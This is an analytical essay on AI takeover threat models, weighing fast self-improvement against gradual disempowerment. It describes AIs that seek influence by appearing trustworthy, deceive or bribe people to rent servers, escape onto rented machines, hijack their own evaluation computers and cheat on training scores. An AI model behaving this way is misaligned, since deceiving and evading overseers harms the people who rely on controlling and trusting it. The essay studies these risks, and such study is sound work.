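Another reader asked why the explosion would have to last more than a few days. Thorstad answered that a short burst of growth would be impressive but would not be a break in history. But to take over, AI only has to improve until it can defeat its opponents. That might happen long before it is as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice, the standard Thorstad takes from the philosopher David Chalmers.

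### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code in 2021, later used chatbots for short snippets, and then began using agents that can write entire files. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether such help is enough to make progress accelerate without growth in staff or computing power.

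They multiply three numbers. One is the return on research. AI developers' research effort has roughly tripled every year, and so has the efficiency of their algorithms (how little computing it takes to train an AI of a given ability), so this number is about 1. Another is how much that efficiency improves the AI. A 1 per cent gain adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, so this number is 6.5. The last, $x$, is the proportional rise in research output from an AI that scores one point higher. The loop sustains itself if

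$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1$$

This requires $x$ to be more than about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. That gain came over about 16 points of progress, which works out at 9 per cent per point. They think even this is probably too high, but expect the real figure to rise as AI improves.

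These numbers fit the formula above. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. Each point increases the amount of research the AIs and their human colleagues can do by 9 per cent, so together they can do about 1.5 times as much in the same time. But the next doubling takes twice as much research, so with no extra staff or chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

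In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research, found that in limited settings, some systems have improved how they produce their own updates, but no study yet shows improvement that reliably accelerates.

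AI may speed up only the easier research, which would weaken the sudden takeover story. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. And if a program already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, even a perfect AI can only double its speed.

One test of this used a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AIs up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

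The newest evidence suggests a much larger effect. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic has set a threshold for stronger precautions, which is met when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, and it let METR spend 11 weeks checking.

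METR published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Using other evidence as well, METR estimated an overall speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. But Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

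Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for an earlier model. If the newer model scored less than five points higher on the index, that doubling would put $x$ above 0.15. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, though, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Even someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

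METR's report is good evidence that AI has sped up AI research, at least on abilities that are easy to test. It doesn't establish that the speed-up will sustain itself, because people still direct the work and Anthropic is still adding computing power. If the company's progress continues at twice its old rate, AI will have sped it up only once. In an intelligence explosion, the rate would have to keep rising after the company stopped adding people and chips.

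### Turning speed into a lead

A fast loop gives one developer a decisive lead only if its rivals don't keep up. Suppose two companies follow the top row of the table, with one six months behind the other. After the first year, the leader's AI is about 1.5 times as capable as its rival's. After 47 months, it is more than a hundred times as capable, because the leader's AI is then doubling in capability about every week. If both companies instead take a year for every doubling, the leader's AI stays about 1.4 times as capable forever. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the rival gradually catches up.

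So this step needs more than steady exponential growth, unless the leader starts far ahead. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that one company is pulling ahead of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months, so Anthropic's main rival is trying to build the same loop. Rivals can also copy published ideas, hire away staff or steal a model. Cunningham and colleagues still worry that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power if progress accelerated.

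Hardware would slow the leader too. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, assumes that each round of self-improvement requires training a new AI with about ten times as much computing. It estimates that all the world's high-end AI chips at the time could perform about $10^{26}$ operations a day. If training a human-level AI takes $10^{26}$ operations, training the next level takes $10^{27}$, or ten days on all those chips. The world has far more chips now, and an AI might find improvements that don't require a full training run. But a leader that needs a large share of the world's chips can't easily pull ahead in secret.

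A hundredfold lead in research ability also doesn't necessarily give a hundredfold lead in power. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate in the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms, such as coding and mathematics, without accelerating in the broader abilities that matter elsewhere. AI might then design successors that are much better at coding and mathematics but no better at commanding troops.

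### From a lead to physical power

The final step depends on returns to intelligence rather than on reinvestment, and slow experiments matter most here. An AI can test a faster algorithm on a computer, but to develop a new weapon or build a factory, it has to wait for cells to grow or machines to arrive.

The plan also has a deadline, because it must succeed before anyone reacts. Suppose an AI has a month before people discover it, and each attempt at building some device has a 20 per cent chance of working. If each attempt takes three days, the AI can make ten, and the chance that at least one works is about 89 per cent. If each takes three weeks, the AI can make only one. More laboratories would allow more attempts at once, but they would also make the AI easier to notice, and it couldn't use the failure of one attempt to improve another made at the same time.

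This is why the sudden story relies heavily on designs that work almost without testing, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that a superintelligence could master the language of DNA in under a week. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* is sceptical of molecular machines for another reason, arguing that living cells are already close to the best tiny machines anyone can build, so artificial ones would share many of their limits. Even if that is right, it rules out only a dramatic improvement on biology. An attacker might do enough harm with something no more efficient than a living thing.

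Thorstad thinks arguments that don't assume an intelligence explosion have to show in detail how hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons could together cause an existential catastrophe. He notes that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably not cause one. But taking control doesn't require killing everyone, since a coup can remove a government while nearly all its citizens survive.

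### One workable route

The usual reply is that an attacker doesn't have to be good at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a chess program rated about 3700, over 800 points above the human record. The author gives the program a position in which White has extra pieces but can't get past Black's defences. A person can easily see the game will be a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White. Stockfish would still beat any human in a normal game. The author concludes that an AI could have obvious weaknesses and still win a fight for control of the future.

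An AI might also avoid slow experiments by using methods that already work, such as breaking into computers, blackmailing officials or paying people to do things for it. Defenders would have to block every such route to power. If there were ten independent routes and each had a 10 per cent chance of being open, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one was.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI must master every science before it can be dangerous, but it is less convincing as a defence of a sudden takeover. The AI must find an open route before a failed attempt on another alerts people. Defenders also know the existing technology, own most of it, and have spent decades preparing for blackmail, hacking and coups. And although the AI needs only one route, it must complete every stage of it. For example, a hacker who controls a ministry's computers still needs soldiers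 or officials to carry out orders.

Stockfish's mistake is also unusually harmless. When it wrongly evaluates a position as winning, it usually draws and can play again. An AI that launched a coup because of the same kind of mistake might never get another chance. Human opponents could also look for and try to exploit the AI's weaknesses, whereas positions like the one in the essay are so rare that Stockfish's developers have had little reason to fix it.

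The sceptical arguments therefore weaken the last step more than the first, especially if the AI must invent new physical technology within days or weeks. Thorstad shows that an explosion needs far more support than Bostrom and Chalmers gave it, but he doesn't show that the loop must fade, and METR's findings make a substantial acceleration more plausible than it was when he wrote. Whether one developer could gain a decisive lead depends largely on how steep that acceleration becomes.

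Much of the difficulty comes from the deadline. An AI with only a month before people discovered it could run one of those three-week experiments. If nobody tried to stop it for ten years, it could run more than 170, one after another.

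## Who rejects a sudden takeover and still expects humans to lose control?

Some researchers expect people to lose control without any AI having to win before a deadline. They think people will openly hand over work and decisions to AI systems because the systems are useful, until it is too late to regain control. They disagree about whether the AIs would seek power or have to disobey anyone, and whether the outcome would be a disaster.

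### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano was for years the best-known defender of the view that AI ability will rise gradually. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. He expected this earlier AI to transform the economy and give its owners almost the same military abilities as the later one would. The very powerful AI would then face opponents with machines nearly as good.

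In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year. The world economy has recently grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. He expected a slow takeoff, but gave a fast one about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

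### Getting what you measure

Christiano described how a slow takeoff could still go wrong in *What failure looks like* (2019). He told the story in two parts.

In the first part, people use AI to pursue goals they can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Nobody can use the same method to find out whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so people get better at reaching measurable goals much faster than at reaching goals they can't measure.

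Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and residents report 600 of them. One policy would prevent 50 crimes, which would cut reports by 30. Another would prevent no crimes but make reporting so tedious that residents reported only half of all crimes, which would cut reports by 100. If the town judges its AI by the number of reports, the AI will choose the second policy. The more policies it can search through, the more it is likely to find that reduce reports without reducing crime.

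Christiano expects the same to happen with profits, complaints and opinion polls. Companies would increasingly make money by manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. Investors would still own the companies, but the advisers around them would mislead them into thinking they were having an impact on the world.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people could for a while fix each problem by choosing a better measure. But as the economy became too complicated to understand, they would need AI to find the fixes too, and would have to judge those fixes by yet another measure. Because people really would be getting richer, there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

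### Systems that want influence

In the second part of the story, some AIs seek influence. Training tries a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. An AI that wanted influence would have a reason to score well, since people deploy the AIs with the best scores. Its developers might not be able to tell it apart from an AI that only wanted to do its job.

Christiano didn't know how often AIs would come to seek influence. He worried because many different goals would give an AI a reason to do so, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its developers intended. He also saw some hope because training changes AIs gradually, so an AI might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

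Testing might make things worse. If people give more responsibility to AIs that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. At first, such AIs would make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company stole its customers' money. But if people dealt with each failure quickly, they might never get a shock large enough to justify an expensive response.

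Eventually, society would depend so heavily on AI that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might cause a few AI systems to misbehave, which would worsen the crisis and cause others to fail. At that point, influence-seeking AIs would gain more by competing for control of what was left than by continuing to behave. Humans could also lose control without violence, for example if military leaders gave an order one day and none of their automated forces obeyed it.

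This ending is sudden, but it doesn't require one AI to gain a huge lead in intelligence. The AIs already run the police, the army and much of the economy, because people spent years handing them those jobs. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees. Almost everyone doing useful work would then be an AI that didn't want people to reverse the decision, and together the AIs could stop people from doing so.

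In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* divides this into 15 per cent for AIs that humans build and 7 per cent for smarter AIs that those AIs build later. He put the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent, so about half of that risk didn't involve a takeover. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures".

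### Critch's production web

The violent half of Christiano's story requires AIs that seek influence, but the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes a loss of control that requires only companies that want to work faster. In the version he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), companies automate their own operations to save time, then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals are also faster.

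An automated mine could sell ore to an automated steelworks, which sells steel to an automated factory, which builds machines for the mine. A steelworks whose human managers took two days to approve each order would lose the contract to one that took two seconds, even if its steel were as good and cost the same. Once every company in the loop is automated, none of them needs people as workers or customers. Critch and Russell call this a *production web*. The companies in it have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and they eventually become harmful.

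Nobody in particular would be to blame, and if one harmful company were shut down, another could take its place. Humanity as a whole could stop the process, but in Critch and Russell's account it never agrees on when to slow down or by how much.

In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues also quote, Critch gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The causes of extinction might include pollution, resource depletion and war. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He described this as an "additional" risk, on top of other dangers from AI.

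The dates are much harder to defend than the mechanism, because competition explains why companies would automate but not why they would finish within fifteen years. The argument also requires the loop to run without any human labor. If the factory still needed human engineers to repair its machines, they could refuse to work until the companies cleaned up the water.

### When society stops needing people

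In Critch's scenario, companies become dangerous when they no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same idea to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that people could permanently lose influence even if AI improved only gradually, no AI sought power, and each AI did what its users asked.

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned if it broadly gives people what they want. People keep it that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the system also depends on their work and thinking, so it has to keep them alive, reasonably educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

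In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because he or she has earned money, and because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn some too. If AI did the work instead, workers would lose most of that income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

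Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI might be able to do the new work too, and companies don't have to pay it a minimum wage. People who expect AI to take over a profession may also stop training for it, which would make human workers less competitive before the AI was ready. Rising wages wouldn't prove that workers were safe. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

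People could lose influence while getting richer. If their total income doubles from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 10,000, they can buy twice as much, but their share of all spending falls from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. It becomes *absolute disempowerment* if people can no longer meet their basic needs. For instance, if AI companies bid up the price of land a hundredfold, people with twice their old income could afford only a fiftieth as much land.

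Culture has had a similar safeguard. A harmful ideology can spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but one that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. If AIs could also create and spread ideas, an ideology could survive without human followers, so it could do people more harm without disappearing. Endlessly patient AI companions might also replace friends and advisers, which would give AI more influence over what people believe.

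Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes manipulative personality called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, and later models were trained on those posts. A few lines of instructions can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. This shows that AIs can pass on a pattern of behaviour nobody designed. But people spread the posts because they found Sydney fascinating, so the example doesn't show that a culture could develop without people.

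Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a country that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Its government depends less on taxes, so it has less reason to give citizens a say, and it can use the oil money or similar income to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could free governments from depending on people for more than taxes, whereas even a dictator with plenty of oil needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to shoot at a crowd.

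A shift in who pays tax can have a large effect on policy even if voters want the same things as before. Suppose a government collects £80 in tax from workers and £20 from AI companies, and tax revenue rises and falls in proportion to output. A law that raises workers' output by 10 per cent and cuts the companies' output by 10 per cent would increase revenue by £6. If the companies paid £80 and the workers £20, the same law would reduce revenue by £6.

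### Why one part of society may not rescue another

People usually count on these systems to keep each other in check, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the systems' influence on each other can also do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could use their profits in the same way to resist rules that would keep people employed.

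Policies that protect people from the effects of AI can still weaken their influence over their government. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay every citizen an income. People would have money again, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would no longer need their taxes. If the government also protected them from manipulative AI by controlling what AIs could publish, it would gain power over what they believed. Giving voters more control over the government would help only as long as AI didn't shape what the voters wanted.

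This argument shows how each remedy could fail, but not that they would all fail together. Norway has earned a fortune from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders. We can't settle the matter from history, because no country has yet stopped needing its people.

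Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't estimate its probability. One of them, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, has separately put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. That can't be compared directly with Critch's 50 per cent, which covers only extinction, because people also use "doom" for futures in which humans survive without any power.

### Hanson's descendants

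The economist Robin Hanson argued against a sudden takeover long before Christiano did, including in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He pointed out that progress usually comes from many small innovations by many organisations, which buy from and copy each other, so one team rarely gets far ahead. Growth might speed up enormously, but Hanson expected this to happen across the whole economy rather than inside one project.

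Robin Hanson still expects humans to lose their leading role. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, people copy human minds into computers, and the copies work too fast for biological humans to compete. Competition fills this economy with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people.

Hanson differs from the others mainly in how he judges such a future. He thinks of AIs as descendants, and points out that descendants have always had different values from their ancestors. A medieval peasant would probably be horrified by modern views on religion and marriage, but had no way to prevent them. Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of change that people would feel about any distant future.

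The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Children inherit their parents' hunger, affection and ability to suffer, however much their opinions differ, but an AI might inherit human writing without any of these. Parents also usually die of old age, whereas the companies in Critch's scenario would make the planet uninhabitable for people who were still alive. Someone could agree with Hanson that values will always change and still object to that outcome.

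According to Kulveit and colleagues, Hanson argued in 2023 and 2024 that a different danger, "cultural drift", could do catastrophic harm because competition no longer weeds out harmful cultures as well as it once did. This is close to their own argument about culture, although Hanson's doesn't require AI.

### Which AIs would have to misbehave?

The accounts differ in what has to go wrong.

| Account | Must the AIs seek power? | Could each AI be doing what its owner asked? | Do people stay in charge? |
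|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's measurable goals | No | Yes, but only by the measure the owner chose | In name |
| Christiano's joint failure | Yes | No, though it may seem to be at first | No |
| Critch's production web | No | Yes | No, and they probably die out |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Yes | Perhaps in name |
| Hanson's descendants | No | Not necessarily, as their values may differ | Probably not |

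These differences affect which precautions would work. A perfect test for hidden ambitions would prevent Christiano's joint failure, but Critch's companies would pass it. Making every AI obey its owner wouldn't stop the owners from competing with each other. Some people think owning the companies would be enough to keep humans in control, while others think the owners would eventually lose their influence too.

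### Christiano changes his mind about speed

Christiano no longer rejects a sudden takeover. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Raj (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His main concern was that AI might soon take over AI research. Six months of fully automated research, he said, could improve AI's algorithms more than people had in almost a decade. He was very unsure when this would begin, and gave a range of several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*.

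His estimates then rose quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. By November, he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down (Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

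In lectures that month, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. He thought a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. After a takeover, he said, even the American president could no more stop the AIs than one person could stop the American army.

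METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up influenced him, as did a surge in mathematics in October, in which he thought AI brought more progress than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects AI research to be similar to mathematics, though messier and more limited by computing power. Infobae adds that he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two thirds, but had low confidence in the data.

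Christiano has changed his mind more about how fast AI will take off than about what goes wrong. In 2019, he wrote that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the familiar story of one powerful AI, with the same basic problems arising inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. In his lectures, he similarly describes how training rewards AIs for high scores, so they learn to cheat, and how penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

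Christiano's main example is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents neither treated people as obstacles nor tried to take over completely. Zvi shares many of Christiano's fears but notes that an AI might stop once it had secured a high score, which would make it much less dangerous than one that kept seeking influence.

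Christiano's old test could show whether he was right to change his mind. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the world economy then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast, because the economy would not first have doubled over four years.

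## Do the gradual and multipolar stories rest on the same assumption about intelligence?

The gradual story has two versions, and only one assumes that greater intelligence brings greater power. In that version, AIs gain control because each of them is much smarter than a person, so year after year they make better investments, win more arguments and outmanoeuvre their rivals. In the other version, AIs gain control by replacing people, and they don't have to be smarter than the people they replace. They first match the cost of human workers, then become cheaper and faster, and their owners can copy them at will.

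Grace's slow route belongs to the first version, because its AIs gain resources through "far greater intelligence". Hanson's *The Age of Em* is the clearest case of the second, because its minds start out no more intelligent than the people they were copied from. Critch's production web also belongs to the second, because its companies win by being faster. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about "more competitive machine alternatives" to people, which could mean better ones or just cheaper ones. A few of their worst outcomes, such as propaganda that can reliably override people's judgement, seem to need superior intelligence.

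### If extra intelligence bought nothing

If the sceptics are completely right, and extra intelligence is useless once a mind is as able as the best people, the first version of the slow story fails. An AI ten times as intelligent as a good fund manager would invest no better than she does, and it would start without her money or contacts.

The second version still holds, because a ceiling on how well anyone can do a job doesn't limit how cheaply a machine can do it. Imagine that companies paid people to play noughts and crosses. A program couldn't play better than a competent person, but it could play a million games for a few dollars at most, so the companies would have no reason to keep paying people. Forecasting may be an early example, since AIs are now roughly as good as professionals at a tiny fraction of the price.

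Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, studies what would happen to wages if computers could do all economically valuable work. He finds that wages converge to the *opportunity cost* of the computing needed to do the same work, meaning what that computing could earn elsewhere. If the computers needed to do an accountant's work for a year could earn £100,000 designing drugs instead, the accountant can still charge about £100,000. Once computers are so plentiful that the same amount of computing earns only £1,000 anywhere, the accountant can't charge more than about £1,000. The share of national income that goes to workers falls towards zero, even if AI does no job better than a person.

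Flat returns to intelligence would also make the world more multipolar. If no AI could be much better than its rivals, no owner could pull far ahead by having a cleverer one, which would make a sudden takeover less likely. But companies with equally good AIs would have to compete more on price. Two law firms, for example, would win clients from each other mainly by charging less, and the biggest saving left might be replacing their remaining human staff. The limits that make a sudden takeover less likely could therefore increase the pressure to replace people.

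To argue that AI won't replace people, a sceptic would need evidence that some limit will keep AI below human level in a job the economy can't do without. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. He expects the economy to automate all bottleneck work as computing expands, while perhaps leaving some supplementary work to people. If he is wrong about even one bottleneck, people could keep a lot of influence. For example, if only people could repair power lines, striking repair crews would still have bargaining power in an economy with ten billion AIs. But chaos, irreducible computations and slow experiments give no reason to expect such a job to exist, because people face the same limits.

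### Karnofsky's copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known calculation of how many human-level AIs there could be. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he assumes that the first such AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do by working remotely from a computer. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for an early arrival. Training the AI takes $10^{30}$ operations, and running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second. The computing that went into training could therefore run the AI for

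$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The computers would still be there afterwards, too. A company that had trained the AI in six months could run about 600 million copies at once on the same machines. The AIs could then earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky calls this a "population explosion".

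The result depends heavily on the two inputs. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing to run, there would be 3 million of them instead of 300 million. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, calculates that $10^{30}$ operations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of the world's yearly output. His scenario therefore also requires computing to become much cheaper.

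*The Adolescence of Technology* gives a more recent and smaller estimate. Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at the lowest speed would do as much work as 10 million people, while five million at the highest speed would do as much as 500 million.

Karnofsky uses these numbers to argue that AIs could overthrow humanity without being smarter than people. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to do this and work together. His argument answers sceptics who think that only a superintelligence would be dangerous, but it still depends on AIs turning against people, whereas in the replacement story each AI can do the job its owner gave it.

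The difference matters in a multipolar world. People often object that if many companies and governments have AIs, the AIs will keep each other in check. Cold Takes replies that the outcome depends on the AIs' total strength relative to humans'. That is true only if the AIs act together. If AIs controlled 60 per cent of the world's military power but formed three hostile groups of equal size, people with the remaining 40 per cent would be stronger than any one group. Replacement does not require the AIs to cooperate, because three rival AIs that take the jobs of three different professions reduce people's influence just as much as three cooperating ones would.

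Grace adds that how much power AIs could take depends not just on their number but on what share of their thinking goes into pursuing their own goals, and what share of that goes into gaining power. If 300 million AIs spent 99.9 per cent of their time on the work people gave them, they would have the equivalent of 300,000 full-time plotters. That is about three times the workforce of the Manhattan Project, but tiny compared with the number of people who work for the world's governments and armies.

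### Diminishing returns to numbers

Numbers and speed have diminishing returns too, since a million AIs have to wait as long for an experiment as one does. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* lists other delays in turning a design into a physical product. Companies usually have to build a series of prototypes, with parts that may not be available, then run customer trials, get regulatory approval and market the product while competitors lobby against it. Managing so many workers is also a problem. A company could probably keep a thousand new robots busy in a mine, but a thousand new office workers would need job descriptions, managers and some way to avoid duplicating each other's work. AIs might manage other AIs, and research may be easier to divide up than most office work. The post still expresses doubt that anyone could put hundreds of millions of AIs to useful work within a year, but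 it also suggests that a takeover wouldn't require so many.

These delays limit how much the AIs can add to the economy, but they don't protect people's jobs. In fact, diminishing returns to numbers are one reason why wages would fall. Economists often assume that output follows the rule

$$Y = L^{0.6} K^{0.4}$$

where $L$ is the number of workers and $K$ is the amount of land, buildings and machinery. With these exponents, workers earn 60 per cent of all income, which is close to the real figure for the United States. The table shows what happens if $K$ stays the same and companies add AI workers that are exactly as productive as people.

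| AI workers for each human worker | Total output | Pay per worker, compared with before | Human wages as a share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 9 | 4 | 40 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 99 | 16 | 16 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

In the last row, the economy has a hundred times as many workers but produces only 16 times as much. Even with returns falling this steeply, each person's pay drops by 84 per cent, because every worker shares the same buildings and machines with 99 others. Companies would probably build more factories, so pay would fall less. Human wages would still shrink to 0.6 per cent of all income, because people would do only one hundredth of the work.

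A sceptic who says that a million extra minds would accomplish little may be right about science, but AI could still replace accountants. The argument works better against the sudden story, in which the AIs need to accomplish something extraordinary in a short time.

### Turning work into power

Work can bring people power because they get paid, and can save the money and use it to buy land or support a political party. Grace notes that AIs may not be paid, since they don't need wages to motivate them, and that without legal rights they would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. But even in an imagined world where AIs can't vote or own anything and nearly everyone distrusts them, she sees a constant risk that they will persuade people to give them power by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

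Karnofsky thinks hostile AIs could get around the law with human help. They might bribe, blackmail or deceive people into renting servers and buying buildings for them. The property would officially belong to a human, so the authorities might not notice anything unusual. Even a single AI that escaped onto a few rented servers could start a trading business that looked like any other. Or AIs might stay on their owner's computers and pretend to do their jobs. All these methods involve crimes or lies that someone might expose, and an AI with human-level ability would be no better at covering them up than a clever human criminal.

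In the replacement story, AIs don't need to break the law or own anything. A pension fund manager controls far more money than she owns. If an AI takes her job, it controls the same money without any change in property law. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that some AIs may effectively own themselves, for example by running a company with no active human owner, but most of their argument doesn't depend on this.

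Trust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose replacing a worker with an AI would save £40,000 a year, but the employer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the AI will do something disastrous. The employer should make the switch if the disaster would cost £1 million, because the expected loss is £10,000 a year, but not if it would cost £10 million, because the expected loss is then £100,000. Distrust would therefore protect generals and nuclear engineers for longer than clerks. But if years of good behaviour convinced the employer that the annual risk was below 0.4 per cent, the AI would become the better choice even in the £10 million case.

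### How long would it take?

A simple growth model can illustrate how much the returns matter. Suppose AIs control a share $s$ of the world's resources, and those resources grow faster than everyone else's by $g$ a year. The time until AIs control half of everything is

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)$$

The table assumes that AIs start with 1 per cent. The numbers are only an illustration, not a forecast.

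| Growth advantage of AI-controlled resources | Years until AIs control half |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points a year | 230 |
| 10 percentage points a year | 46 |
| 17 percentage points a year | 27 |

If limits on intelligence cut the AIs' growth advantage from 17 percentage points to 2, they would still reach a half share, but about two centuries later. Lower returns prevent this outcome only if the advantage falls to zero or shrinks quickly enough. For instance, if the advantage were 10 points for the first decade, 5 for the second, and kept halving each decade, the AIs' share would level off at about 7 per cent. The advantage could shrink like this if AI-run companies first took over the industries that suited them best, then gained less from each new one.

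The growth advantage doesn't have to come from intelligence. Suppose AI-run and human-run companies both earn 5 per cent a year on their assets. The AI-run companies reinvest all of it, while the human-run companies pay 2 percentage points to owners, who spend the money. The AI-run companies then grow 2 points faster, although their managers are no cleverer. A tax that took 2 points of the AI-run companies' return would remove their advantage, however clever their managers were.

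People could also hand over control to AIs much faster than AIs could gain it by growing. If people transferred 2 per cent of what they still controlled to AI managers every year, AIs would control half of everything after about 34 years, even if they had no growth advantage.

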